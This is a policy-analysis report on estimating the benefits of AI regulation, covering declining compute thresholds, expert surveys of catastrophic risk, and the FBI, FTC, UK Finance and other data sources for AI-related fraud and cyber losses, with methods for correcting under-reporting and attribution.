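The testing rule applies to the most advanced models, but a capability that only those models have this year may be widely available in a few years. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives an example. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to many small developers and perhaps to individuals, which the paper calls impractical and undesirable.

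Many rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), better algorithms lower the computing power that a dangerous capability requires, so regulators have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same danger. Training also becomes harder to detect as better hardware fits the same computing power into smaller facilities and new training methods let developers spread the work across many sites.

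Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. An agency could require an American developer to test such a model before release, but nobody can recall the copies afterward, and users can remove the safeguards. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the spread of capable models outside the large developers as less visible to regulators and harder to enforce rules against.

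*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, puts these trends into an economic model. In the model, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire it, including more of those the authorities want to stop. Enforcement then becomes more expensive and may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same.

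In this model, measures that make a capability more expensive, such as export controls or rules on access to cloud computing, delay the actors for whom it is only just worth the price, and only for a limited time. Suppose copying a capability costs $80 million today and the cost halves every year. A group willing to pay $10 million can afford it in three years. If a control doubles the cost, the group has to wait four years instead. A group willing to pay $200 million can afford the capability immediately, with or without the control.

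A delay is worth much less than prevention. At a 3 percent discount rate, postponing a certain $200 billion loss by one year is worth about $5.8 billion. To claim a larger benefit, an analyst has to show what people would do with the extra year. Sytsma advises spending it on defenses and on controlling the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, because those things may stay scarce after the models become common. Sytsma also favors enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. The framework is deliberately simplified and does not provide a probability for the testing rule, but it gives a strong reason not to assume the same coverage for every year of an assessment.

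If attackers switch from the tested models to the cheaper copies, the testing rule prevents less harm each year. If the copies instead attract new attackers, total risk rises and the tested models account for a smaller share of it, but the rule may prevent as much harm as before.

In the case where attackers switch, effectiveness is 30 percent, and coverage starts at 80 percent and shrinks by a fifth each year. The rule covers a third of the risk by the fifth year and about a tenth by the tenth. At a 3 percent discount rate, the ten-year benefit is $1.9 billion, compared with $4.1 billion if coverage stayed at 80 percent. The costs are about $4.3 billion either way, unless the agency narrows the rule as it becomes less useful.

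### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe if companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The mean five-year probability of a catastrophe from AI with capabilities such as deception or weapons design fell from 21.5 percent under business as usual to 12 percent with these efforts. It fell from 21 percent to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17 percent to 7 percent for competition between developers.

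An agency could wrongly claim one of these differences as the effect of its own rule. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent, spread evenly over five years, is 1.9 percentage points a year. For the $200 billion event, that reduction would be worth $3.8 billion a year, almost 24 times the benefit of the testing rule at 10 percent effectiveness.

Treating the whole difference in estimated risk as the benefit of one rule would credit that rule with the combined efforts of companies and governments. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of those efforts short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Their study design also can't show why the largest reductions came where the risk was highest. The experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, or the high starting estimates may have left more room to fall. The difference is useful mainly as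 a check, because a claim that a single testing rule cut the risk by more than all these efforts together would need very good evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's study comes closer to what an assessment needs, because it named specific safeguards. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The experts' median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rose to 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if two safeguards were in place. One was to keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other was a legal requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders.

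The reduction is 0.85 percentage points a year, about two-thirds of the total risk in that scenario. An analyst could put a value on it, but only for both safeguards together and assuming AI had already made the virus that easy to produce. If only the US required screening, attackers might still order from suppliers in other countries. Even so, the experts estimated the effect of specific measures on a defined harm, and regulators would benefit from more studies of this kind.

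RAND has asked experts about legal measures more directly. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran an online Delphi study with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy in January and February 2025. The participants evaluated 11 categories of measures that might give developers reasons to make a catastrophe less likely. They were not very optimistic about any category and judged most to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility. Over the three rounds, they became more skeptical about the feasibility of most categories.

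The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The participants also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest improvements that could come sooner, namely legal protection for researchers who look for flaws and well-designed programs for disclosing them.

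An agency can't use these seemingly unfavorable ratings to estimate the testing rule's effectiveness. Feasibility includes whether a government is likely to adopt a measure, while an impact assessment estimates what would happen if it did. A strict audit requirement could have little chance of adoption in Washington and still reduce the risk a great deal if adopted. The panel was also small, and it met long before the 2026 accord. The study gives an agency a reason to include a disclosure program among its alternatives, but the agency would need separate estimates of how much risk each alternative removes.

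### Countervailing risks

A rule that reduces one risk can increase another, which analysts call a countervailing risk. The testing rule might delay a model that defenders would have used to find and repair security flaws, or it might drive customers to untested foreign models. If either effect added 0.05 percentage points to the yearly probability of the $200 billion event, it would cancel $100 million of the rule's expected annual benefit. Whoever estimates the rule's effectiveness should check whether the estimate already includes these effects, to avoid subtracting them twice.

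A broader argument is that compliance spending itself causes deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, a response to a draft White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, argues that companies pay for compliance with money that would otherwise have gone to employees, customers and shareholders. People with lower incomes spend less on things that protect them, such as home security or a healthier way of life, and some of them die as a result. The article estimates one additional death for roughly every $75 million of lost income, but notes that estimates vary. At that rate, the testing rule's $500 million cost would cause between six and seven deaths a year.

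In the article's example, a regulation costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives five years later. The spending causes about 13 deaths at first. But three-quarters of the money would otherwise have gone into investments growing at 7 percent a year, so the lost income keeps increasing, and the article concludes that the deaths outnumber the lives saved after about ten years. This result is hard to reproduce, because simple compounding takes more than thirty years to reach 50 deaths, even if the income needed to prevent a death rises by only 2 percent a year, as the article assumes.

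The main reply is that a cost-benefit analysis already counts this loss, because the $500 million stands for everything people would have done with the money, including making themselves safer. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies should consider countervailing risks, but only harms that the rule's direct cost does not already include. The circular's 7 percent discount rate represents the return on private investment that a rule displaces, which partly answers the complaint that agencies ignore forgone investment.

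The institute's own figure of one death per $75 million in costs also limits how often the argument could change a decision. Suppose an agency values preventing one expected death at $10 million, a round number for illustration. A rule that passes a cost-benefit test on lives alone then costs at most $10 million for each life it saves, so it saves at least seven and a half lives for each death its costs cause.

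The institute is right that many AI rules are not meant to save lives, and the comparison above does not help with those. But lost income has the same effect on health whether people lose it to compliance costs or to fraud, so the analyst has to count the money a rule saves as well as the money it costs. If the $200 billion disaster caused only financial losses, the testing rule at 10 percent effectiveness would leave the country $340 million a year poorer, which implies four or five deaths a year. At 30 percent effectiveness, the country would be $20 million a year poorer, which implies about one death every four years.

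## Data sources for AI-related fraud and cyber losses

Fraud and cyberattacks are the best-recorded AI harms. To value the harm that an AI rule could prevent, an analyst needs the total money lost in one country over a known period to crimes that involved AI. A count of incidents is less useful, though it can show what kinds of harm occur, including new ones.

In 2026, the FBI published its first total for losses from AI-related crime, using a loose definition of AI involvement. British banks publish more carefully checked figures for fraud losses, but these figures have no AI category.

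### The FBI's complaint center

Victims of online crime in the United States can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints for the year and $20.9 billion in losses, 26 percent more than in 2024. For the first time, it also counts AI-related complaints. There were 22,364 of these (2.2 percent of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3 percent of all losses).

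The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. This can include scams that didn't use AI, such as a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program, and miss scams that did, such as a call in a relative's cloned voice that the victim believed was real. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the IC3 form has no set field for victims to mark a complaint as a scam, so FBI analysts depend on what people write in an open text box. The AI label probably has the same weakness.

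| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
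| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI total. Criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and make videos of celebrities endorsing the scheme. Wire transfers ordered by a cloned executive get more press attention. They count as business email compromise, for which the FBI recorded only 135 AI-related complaints, with an average loss of $224,000 per victim. The losses listed by type of crime add up to about $799 million, and the other $95 million of the AI total is not in any listed category.

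The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall and infers that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of these scams used no AI.

The FBI's ransomware loss figures are much too low to use in an assessment. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The FBI's total usually leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside specialists, and some victims report no loss, so the 3,611 complaints average less than $9,000 each. The total also leaves out attacks that companies report directly to FBI field offices. Sixteen of the complaints were AI-related, and their recorded losses were zero, which is little evidence of what those attacks cost.

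An analyst could use the $893 million in an impact assessment as a first estimate of reported losses, with these faults stated beside it. Preventing half of these losses would save about $447 million a year in recorded fraud, less than the hypothetical testing rule's yearly cost of $500 million. Tests for dangerous capabilities would probably prevent much less than half, since a scammer needs only an ordinary chatbot.

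### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps fraud reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. According to *The Rising Scam Economy*, the FTC's March 2026 testimony to Congress, consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, half of it to investment scams.

Nearly 180 organizations contribute data to the FTC, including state attorneys general, Microsoft, Western Union and IC3. Adding the FTC's $15.9 billion to IC3's $20.9 billion would therefore count some losses twice. The FTC's total is smaller even though it includes data from IC3, probably because the FTC concentrates on consumers while IC3 also counts crimes against businesses.

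The FTC's testimony breaks losses down by type of fraud, method of payment and how the scammer made contact, but gives no figure for losses involving AI. It mentions AI mainly in cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do or how much money customers could make with them. The sellers in those cases may not have used any AI, so if the FTC added an AI category, it would have to separate these cases from frauds that criminals commit with AI.

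Losses to imposter scams are a possible proxy for AI-related fraud, since voice cloning should make it easier to impersonate a relative or a bank. The FTC (2026) reports that people lost $3.5 billion to imposters in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. But reported losses to all fraud rose by almost 430 percent over the same period, so imposter scams became a smaller share of the total. The growth in reported losses came largely from more people losing $100,000 or more, so a few very large cases can change the figures substantially.

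Most victims of fraud never report it. After adjusting for this, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the reported losses.

### British bank fraud

The best UK loss figures come from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, which collects them from banks, card issuers and the companies that process card payments. It counts only confirmed cases in which someone lost money, and it reports gross losses, including money that a bank later recovers. Each case is one defrauded card or account, so a person defrauded on two cards counts twice.

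UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion, from 4.06 million cases. Of this, £703 million came from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission, often with stolen card details. Losses from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, rose by 19 percent to £576 million.

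UK Finance divides authorised fraud into eight types, none of which is specific to AI. Losses to criminals posing as police officers, bank staff or chief executives fell in 2025 to their lowest levels for at least four years, though they should have risen if voice cloning were driving British fraud. AI could still play a large role, because banks were also getting better at stopping such payments, and UK Finance credits prevention and customer education for the fall.

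Losses to investment scams, the category that accounts for most of the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI, reached a record £221.5 million in 2025. But banks record a loss when they confirm the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams may take years to realize they were defrauded. Some of these losses therefore come from scams that began well before the AI tools of 2025 were available.

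The newest UK figures, reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), cover the first half of 2026. Total losses rose by 8 percent on a year earlier to £659.5 million, and authorised fraud rose by 22 percent to £316 million. Within a day, Sputnik's *英媒：英国民众2026上半年因不法人士利用AI诈骗损失约6.6亿英镑* (2026), an item on the Russian state news agency's Chinese site, reported that the British had lost about £660 million to criminals using AI. That sum is the total for all payment fraud and includes £343.5 million of unauthorised fraud, much of it presumably ordinary card theft.

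Case counts from different sources can also move in opposite directions. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of the fraud prevention body Cifas filed more than 220,000 cases to the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. UK Finance recorded 1.64 million unauthorised payment frauds over the same six months, down 17 percent. Both counts can be right because Cifas's figures include identity fraud and account takeovers, which don't always lead to a stolen payment.

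### Breach notifications and the attacks of late 2026

Many countries require organizations to tell a regulator when they lose control of personal data. The EU's data protection law normally gives them 72 hours after they discover the breach. Because reporting is compulsory, these reports should miss fewer cases than a voluntary complaint line, although an organization can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The reports show the number of breaches, and often the number of people affected, but not the money lost. They are also poor evidence of whether AI was involved, because three days after discovering a break-in, a company may not know how the intruders got in, let alone whether they used a language model.

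Breach reports to regulators are useful because they arrive quickly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this can't be confirmed from the count alone. One break-in at a shared software supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and a newly discovered flaw in a popular product can also sharply increase the number of reports.

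On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

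This is stronger evidence that AI contributed, because it comes from specialists who examine attacks, but it still provides no number that an assessment could use. It does affect the choice of policy, because if ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, a rule requiring companies to install updates and use stronger logins might prevent more harm than a rule on AI developers, at a lower cost.

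On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported that month in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. The warning doesn't establish how many attacks succeeded or what they cost.

Together, the three reports are good evidence that attacks increased in the fall of 2026 and that AI was part of the reason. None of the yearly loss totals covers that period. The FBI's latest figures end in December 2025 and UK Finance's end in June 2026, so an analyst who relied on them alone would miss the increase.

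### Insurance claims

Cyber-insurance claims often provide the most complete record of what an attack costs a business. A policy may cover lost income, system repairs, legal fees and sometimes the ransom. Suppose ransomware stops a factory for a week, and the company loses $1 million in output, spends $200,000 on repairs and pays no ransom. IC3 might record a loss of zero. Under a policy that covers both losses with a $100,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $1.1 million and have invoices documenting the claim.

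Insurers also know how many customers they have, so they can calculate expected claims per thousand policies. The FBI can't calculate a similar rate from complaints because it doesn't know how many people would have complained if attacked. If claims per thousand policies double while the mix of customers stays the same, attacks have probably become more frequent or more successful.

The main bias in insurance claims data comes from who buys the insurance. Small firms and public bodies are often uninsured, while insured companies may have better security because insurers ask for it. Losses below the deductible or above the policy limit don't appear in the payments, and policies may exclude some attacks, such as those that count as acts of war. Most claims data is also private, and the insurers that publish summaries usually have a commercial interest in selling policies.

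Insurers don't usually need to know whether a fraud involved AI. They have to establish whether the policy covers a fraudulent transfer, and they pay the same amount whether the voice on the phone was cloned or a skilled human impersonation. A regulator that wanted claims data on AI would probably have to ask insurers to record whether AI was used. Real claims are a separate kind of evidence from the hypothetical disasters that insurers model to set prices.

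### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of cases, mostly drawn from journalism, in which an AI system was involved in harm or a near miss. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 added that year.

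Each of those 1,200 entries may describe a single case or a news story that combines many related ones, so the total is not a count of harmful events. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, about eighty times the number of entries the database added in roughly the first nine months of that year. Analysts cannot estimate the harm by multiplying the database's count by eighty, because journalists choose stories for their interest. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. It also misses harms that don't occur as separate events, such as the effect on education of relying too much on AI.

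What the database can provide is a list of the ways in which harm happens. Hoffmann derived six of them from more than 200 cases and then checked the list against a random sample of 200 incidents:

- Developers build some systems to do harm, such as apps that make fake nude images.
- Users misuse systems that developers built for other purposes.
- Attackers interfere with an AI system.
- The system makes an error or is biased.
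- The people supervising it fail to catch a mistake.
- A system that works as intended causes harm because of where an organization uses it.

Officials can use this list to check that an impact assessment hasn't left out a kind of harm. Many of the incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose, which the testing rule would not cover if it applied only to frontier models. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. This evidence has little bearing on catastrophic harm.

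The OECD runs a similar service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles and groups those that appear to describe the same event. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than human editors could read, but its counts rise and fall with press coverage. For example, thorough reporting on deepfakes before an election could raise the count even if the number of deepfakes stayed the same. Neither the database nor the monitor totals financial losses in the way an impact assessment requires.

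### Estimates from companies

Companies that sell fraud protection or advice publish much larger numbers, which often end up in speeches and articles about AI. In a foreword to UK Finance's 2026 report, two makers of fraud-detection software, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, put worldwide consumer losses to fraud in 2025 at £430 billion, a few paragraphs before describing how criminals use AI. The figure comes from Nasdaq Verafin's own report, and the foreword doesn't explain the method. The figure covers all kinds of fraud, so it is not an estimate of AI fraud.

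BioCatch also reports a 62 percent rise in scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Industry-wide losses to authorised fraud rose by 19 percent that year. Losses could have risen less than attempts if banks blocked more attempts or the average loss was smaller. An assessment should use the losses, because a failed attempt costs its target little.

Probably the best-known forecast is Deloitte's 2024 prediction that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The $40 billion is a forecast of total fraud losses, based on an assumption about how much AI will speed their growth, though people often quote it as the future cost of AI fraud. The starting figure can't measure AI fraud alone, because it is almost as large as the $12.5 billion that IC3 recorded in 2023 for internet crime of every kind.

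Steady growth between Deloitte's two figures would give about $22 billion in 2025, close to IC3's total of $20.9 billion for that year, so the forecast may turn out to be quite accurate. Its accuracy wouldn't show how much of the increase AI caused, and the FBI found a reference to AI in complaints worth only $0.9 billion. An analyst who entered the $40 billion as AI-related harm would be assuming that all of the fraud depended on AI.

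### Proposals for better measurement

Several authors want governments to collect this information deliberately. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue for a standardized, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Hoffmann argues for comprehensive incident reporting, mainly so that governments can notice new kinds of harm early and adapt. For a cost-benefit analysis, the reports would also have to include the size of each loss.

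The US government hasn't yet standardized its figures for ordinary scams. The GAO found that 13 federal agencies work against scams but have no common definition of them and no single estimate of the losses. The FTC and the FBI categorize imposter scams differently, according to National Mortgage News' *Watchdog says FBI should lead coordinated anti-scam strategy*. In April 2025 the GAO recommended that the FTC, the FBI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agree on a definition, make their data compatible and produce one national estimate that allows for unreported cases.

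The FBI accepted the advice on compatible data but rejected the common definition and the national estimate. It argued that it can't force other agencies to adopt a definition, and that making estimates would take staff away from catching criminals. The FTC replied that its legal duties don't match the Federal Reserve's definition of a scam, which the GAO had suggested as a starting point. Bagdoyan points out that the GAO had asked the agencies to work together and never expected the FBI to produce the estimate alone. He adds that good estimates help a government judge whether its spending against fraud is worthwhile. Australia went further by setting up a National Anti-Scam Centre that brings together data from government, police and industry.

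A reporting standard for AI-related fraud should record whether AI was involved, who made that judgment and on what evidence, because a victim, a bank and a police investigator may disagree about the same case. It should also record what the criminals used AI for, since translating an email and cloning a voice may have very different effects on whether a fraud succeeds.

Auditors could independently verify how many of the million complaints filed each year involve AI by taking a random sample and examining the messages, recordings and payments in each case. If they found AI in 10 percent of 2,000 randomly chosen complaints, the true share would probably be between about 9 and 11 percent, provided they could recognize AI use. Because a small number of victims lose most of the money, auditors would need to sample the largest losses more heavily to estimate AI-related dollar losses reliably.

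## Turning recorded losses into harm caused by AI

An agency can have good records of fraud losses and still put no money value on its rule's benefits. In 2024 the FTC issued a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. Its analysis cited reported losses for 2022 of $513 million to government impersonators and $670 million to business impersonators. The agency presented these sums as the scope of the problem, then described the rule's benefits in words. To get from a recorded loss to a benefit, an analyst has to add the losses that nobody reported and, for an AI rule, remove those that AI did not cause:

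harm caused by AI = recorded loss × under-reporting multiplier × AI share × attributable fraction

The under-reporting multiplier is the true loss divided by the recorded loss. The AI share is the share of cases in which criminals used AI. The attributable fraction is the share of those cases' losses that would not have occurred without AI.

Suppose a country records $10 billion of fraud in a year, and victims report half of what they lose. Criminals use AI in 20 percent of cases, and a quarter of the loss in those cases would not have occurred without it. The harm caused by AI is $10 billion × 2 × 20% × 25%, or $1 billion. These inputs are invented, and a careful analyst would use a range for each.

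| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low | Harm if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting multiplier | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 | $750 million to $2.5 billion |
| AI share | 5% | 20% | 40% | 8 | $250 million to $2 billion |
| Attributable fraction | 10% | 25% | 60% | 6 | $400 million to $2.4 billion |
| All three together | $75 million | $1 billion | $12 billion | 160 | |

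A rule costing $500 million a year would have a net loss if AI fraud causes $75 million in harm a year, even if the rule ended that fraud completely. If the harm is $12 billion a year, the rule would break even by preventing about 4 percent of it.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If they vary independently, and equal percentage changes within each range are equally likely, 90 percent of results fall between about $230 million and $4 billion. The top of that narrower range is still about 17 times the bottom.

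The AI share has the widest proportional range and is probably the easiest to narrow. If an audit of sampled complaints, like the one in the previous section, put the share between 9 and 11 percent, the overall range would shrink from 160-fold to about 24-fold. An analyst who applied the AI share of complaints to the dollar total could still be badly wrong, because the AI share of losses in the FBI's 2025 figures was about twice as large.

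### How much of the loss AI caused

After such an audit, the attributable fraction would be the most uncertain input. It equals one minus the ratio of the loss without AI to the loss with AI, and nobody can observe the loss without AI.

The criminals behind a fake AI trading fund would probably have promised profits from something else without the AI boom, so the attributable fraction is close to zero. A call in a grandson's cloned voice is harder to judge. It looks more like harm caused by AI, but criminals were impersonating relatives long before they could clone voices. The GAO's Bagdoyan describes text messages asking for money for a supposed family member as an early and common scheme.

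Researchers could measure part of the attributable fraction by sending simulated scam messages to people who had agreed to take part in a study of fraud, with AI writing half the messages and people writing the rest. If 12 in every 1,000 recipients fell for the AI messages and 9 in every 1,000 fell for the others, AI would be responsible for 3 of every 12 victims of the AI messages, an attributable fraction of 25 percent.

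This experiment would not measure the effect of AI on the number of attempts. If AI also lets a gang send 20,000 messages instead of 10,000, the gang finds 240 victims instead of 90, and the fraction rises to 63 percent. But a gang without AI might hire more people to write messages. If they found half of the additional 150 victims, the fraction would fall to 31 percent. An analyst therefore needs evidence on how criminals work as well as how victims respond. Evidence on criminals could come from seized records or from gangs that lost access to a tool.

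### Unreported losses

The FTC (2025) has published an unusually clear account of how it adjusts for unreported fraud. Researchers took nine of the agency's cases against fraudulent companies and checked how many of the known victims had complained. The average reporting rate was 2.0 percent in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases with a higher average. The agency divided the losses reported for 2024 by these rates:

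- Losses under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion
- Losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 6.7% = about $188 billion

Together these make up the agency's upper estimate of $195.9 billion, which implies a multiplier of about 15. The average loss was below $10,000 in all nine cases, but losses of $10,000 or more made up 93 percent of the reported money and came from 13 percent of the people who reported a loss. If every victim who lost at least $10,000 had complained, the total would be $31.3 billion, which is about 2.5 times the reported amount and about a sixth of the upper estimate.

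If the multiplier is 15 instead of 5, the upper estimate in the invented example rises from $12 billion to $36 billion, and under-reporting becomes the most uncertain input. The best study to narrow that uncertainty would repeat the matching exercise for large losses, for example by comparing banks' confirmed frauds above $10,000 with the complaints that victims filed.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, multiplies FBI-recorded losses from every type of crime by 7.1, because a 2017 Justice Department survey found that about 14 percent of fraud victims report to law enforcement. This raises the FBI's $893 million of AI-related losses to an estimated true cost of $6.3 billion.

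The 14 percent is the share of victims who report, but the group applies it to the amount of money lost. Suppose nine people lose $100 each, one loses $10,000, and only the last complains. Only one victim in ten has reported, but that victim's loss is 92 percent of the total. A multiplier of ten would turn a true loss of $10,900 into $100,000. The method could also understate losses, because some victims tell the local police but not the FBI, and the survey counts them as having reported.

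The group also leaves out the attributable fraction, so its $6.3 billion is at most an estimate of losses in cases that mention AI. If AI caused the illustrative 25 percent of those losses, the harm would be about $1.6 billion. Also using the FTC's lower multiplier of 2.5 would reduce it to about $560 million.

### When a few answers dominate a survey

A government could avoid the problem of unreported cases by asking a random sample of people what they lost, but the results can be very inaccurate. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016), the classic criticism of this method, explains why. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each answer represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the claim is true.

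In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, staff discarded two answers out of about 5,000, one of which claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion, raising the estimate of total losses from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion. The agency's published estimates were $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008, so the apparent fall and recovery may depend largely on the decision to discard those two answers.

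Even a large survey can give an imprecise estimate of losses, because most people have lost nothing. If fraud affects 2 percent of the population, a survey of 1,000 people finds about 20 victims. If losses are as unequal as US household wealth, one of those 20 will typically account for about half of the total losses. False answers also matter more when the crime is rare. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent invent a loss, invented losses could make up to half of the estimate.

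Errors in survey answers tend to push the estimate up, because people can exaggerate their losses without limit but can't report a loss below zero. Sampling error can push it down. If losses are as unequal as wealth, the top 0.01 percent of people account for about 11 percent of total losses, and a survey of 1,000 people has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Most surveys would miss these people and give a slightly low estimate, while a few would include one and give an estimate that is far too high.

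Florêncio and Herley advise rejecting any estimate published without a median, because a mean far above the median suggests that a few people's losses dominate the estimate. In one set of FBI complaints, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. They also point to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, which adds a sample of very rich households. A fraud survey could similarly add a sample of people whose banks had recorded large suspicious payments.

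*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* concludes that existing cybercrime surveys deserve no trust at all. That conclusion applies less strongly to complaint totals. A false $50,000 loss reported in a survey of 1,000 people can add $10 billion to a national estimate, while a false $50,000 complaint to the FBI adds only $50,000 to the total, or $355,000 after multiplying by 7.1.

### Stolen money as a transfer

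Even a perfect estimate of what victims lost might not be the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis. Economists usually treat a payment from one person to another as a transfer, which leaves society's total wealth unchanged. When a thief takes $1,000, the victim is $1,000 poorer and the thief is $1,000 richer. On this view, the cost to society is the resources that people use up or forgo because of the crime, and the suffering it causes:

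- Defense includes security software, fraud staff and extra checks that delay honest payments.
- Recovery includes the time that victims, banks and police spend dealing with the crime.
- Lost trade is the value of purchases and payments that people avoid because they fear fraud.
- Distress includes anxiety, shame and loss of trust in other people.

Fraud totals leave out most of these costs, and some are large. In the FTC's 2006 survey, half of identity theft victims needed no more than four hours to sort out their problems, but one in ten spent at least 55 hours. At $30 an hour, 55 hours is worth $1,650, close to the survey's average loss of $1,876.

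A British regulator has used the idea of a transfer in two assessments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) analyzed a rule that would make banks reimburse customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money. It left out the reimbursements because the banks' loss was the customers' gain, and concentrated on the costs of preventing fraud and delaying honest payments. The regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) did the same for a proposal to cut the maximum claim from £415,000 to £85,000.

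Money that passes from a bank to its customer stays within the law-abiding public. Money that passes from a victim to a thief does not, and there are good arguments for counting the victim's full loss:

- The thief may be abroad. Bagdoyan describes foreign call centers that defraud Americans, and under the 2003 Circular A-4 their gains would not belong in an agency's main total.
- An analyst can refuse to count criminal gains at all. Few people would accept a burglar's profit as a benefit of weak locks.
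- The proceeds can finance further harm. Bagdoyan notes that they may be linked to human trafficking.
- Criminals use up resources too. If gangs keep entering the business until fraud pays no better than honest work, much of the money they steal goes on staff, equipment and software that could have produced something useful.

Counting the victim's full loss seems the better default for an American assessment, provided the analyst shows the stolen money separately from the resource costs. The main argument against this is consistency, because an analyst who takes a global view and gives everyone's income equal weight has no purely economic reason to exclude the thief's gain.

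Suppose AI causes $1 billion of theft, 70 percent of the money goes abroad, and the resource costs and distress are worth another $300 million. An analyst who treats all theft as a transfer would report $300 million of harm. One who adds only the $700 million that leaves the country would report $1 billion, and one who adds every victim's full loss would report $1.3 billion. The analyst must also avoid counting the same theft twice when a bank reimburses the victim.

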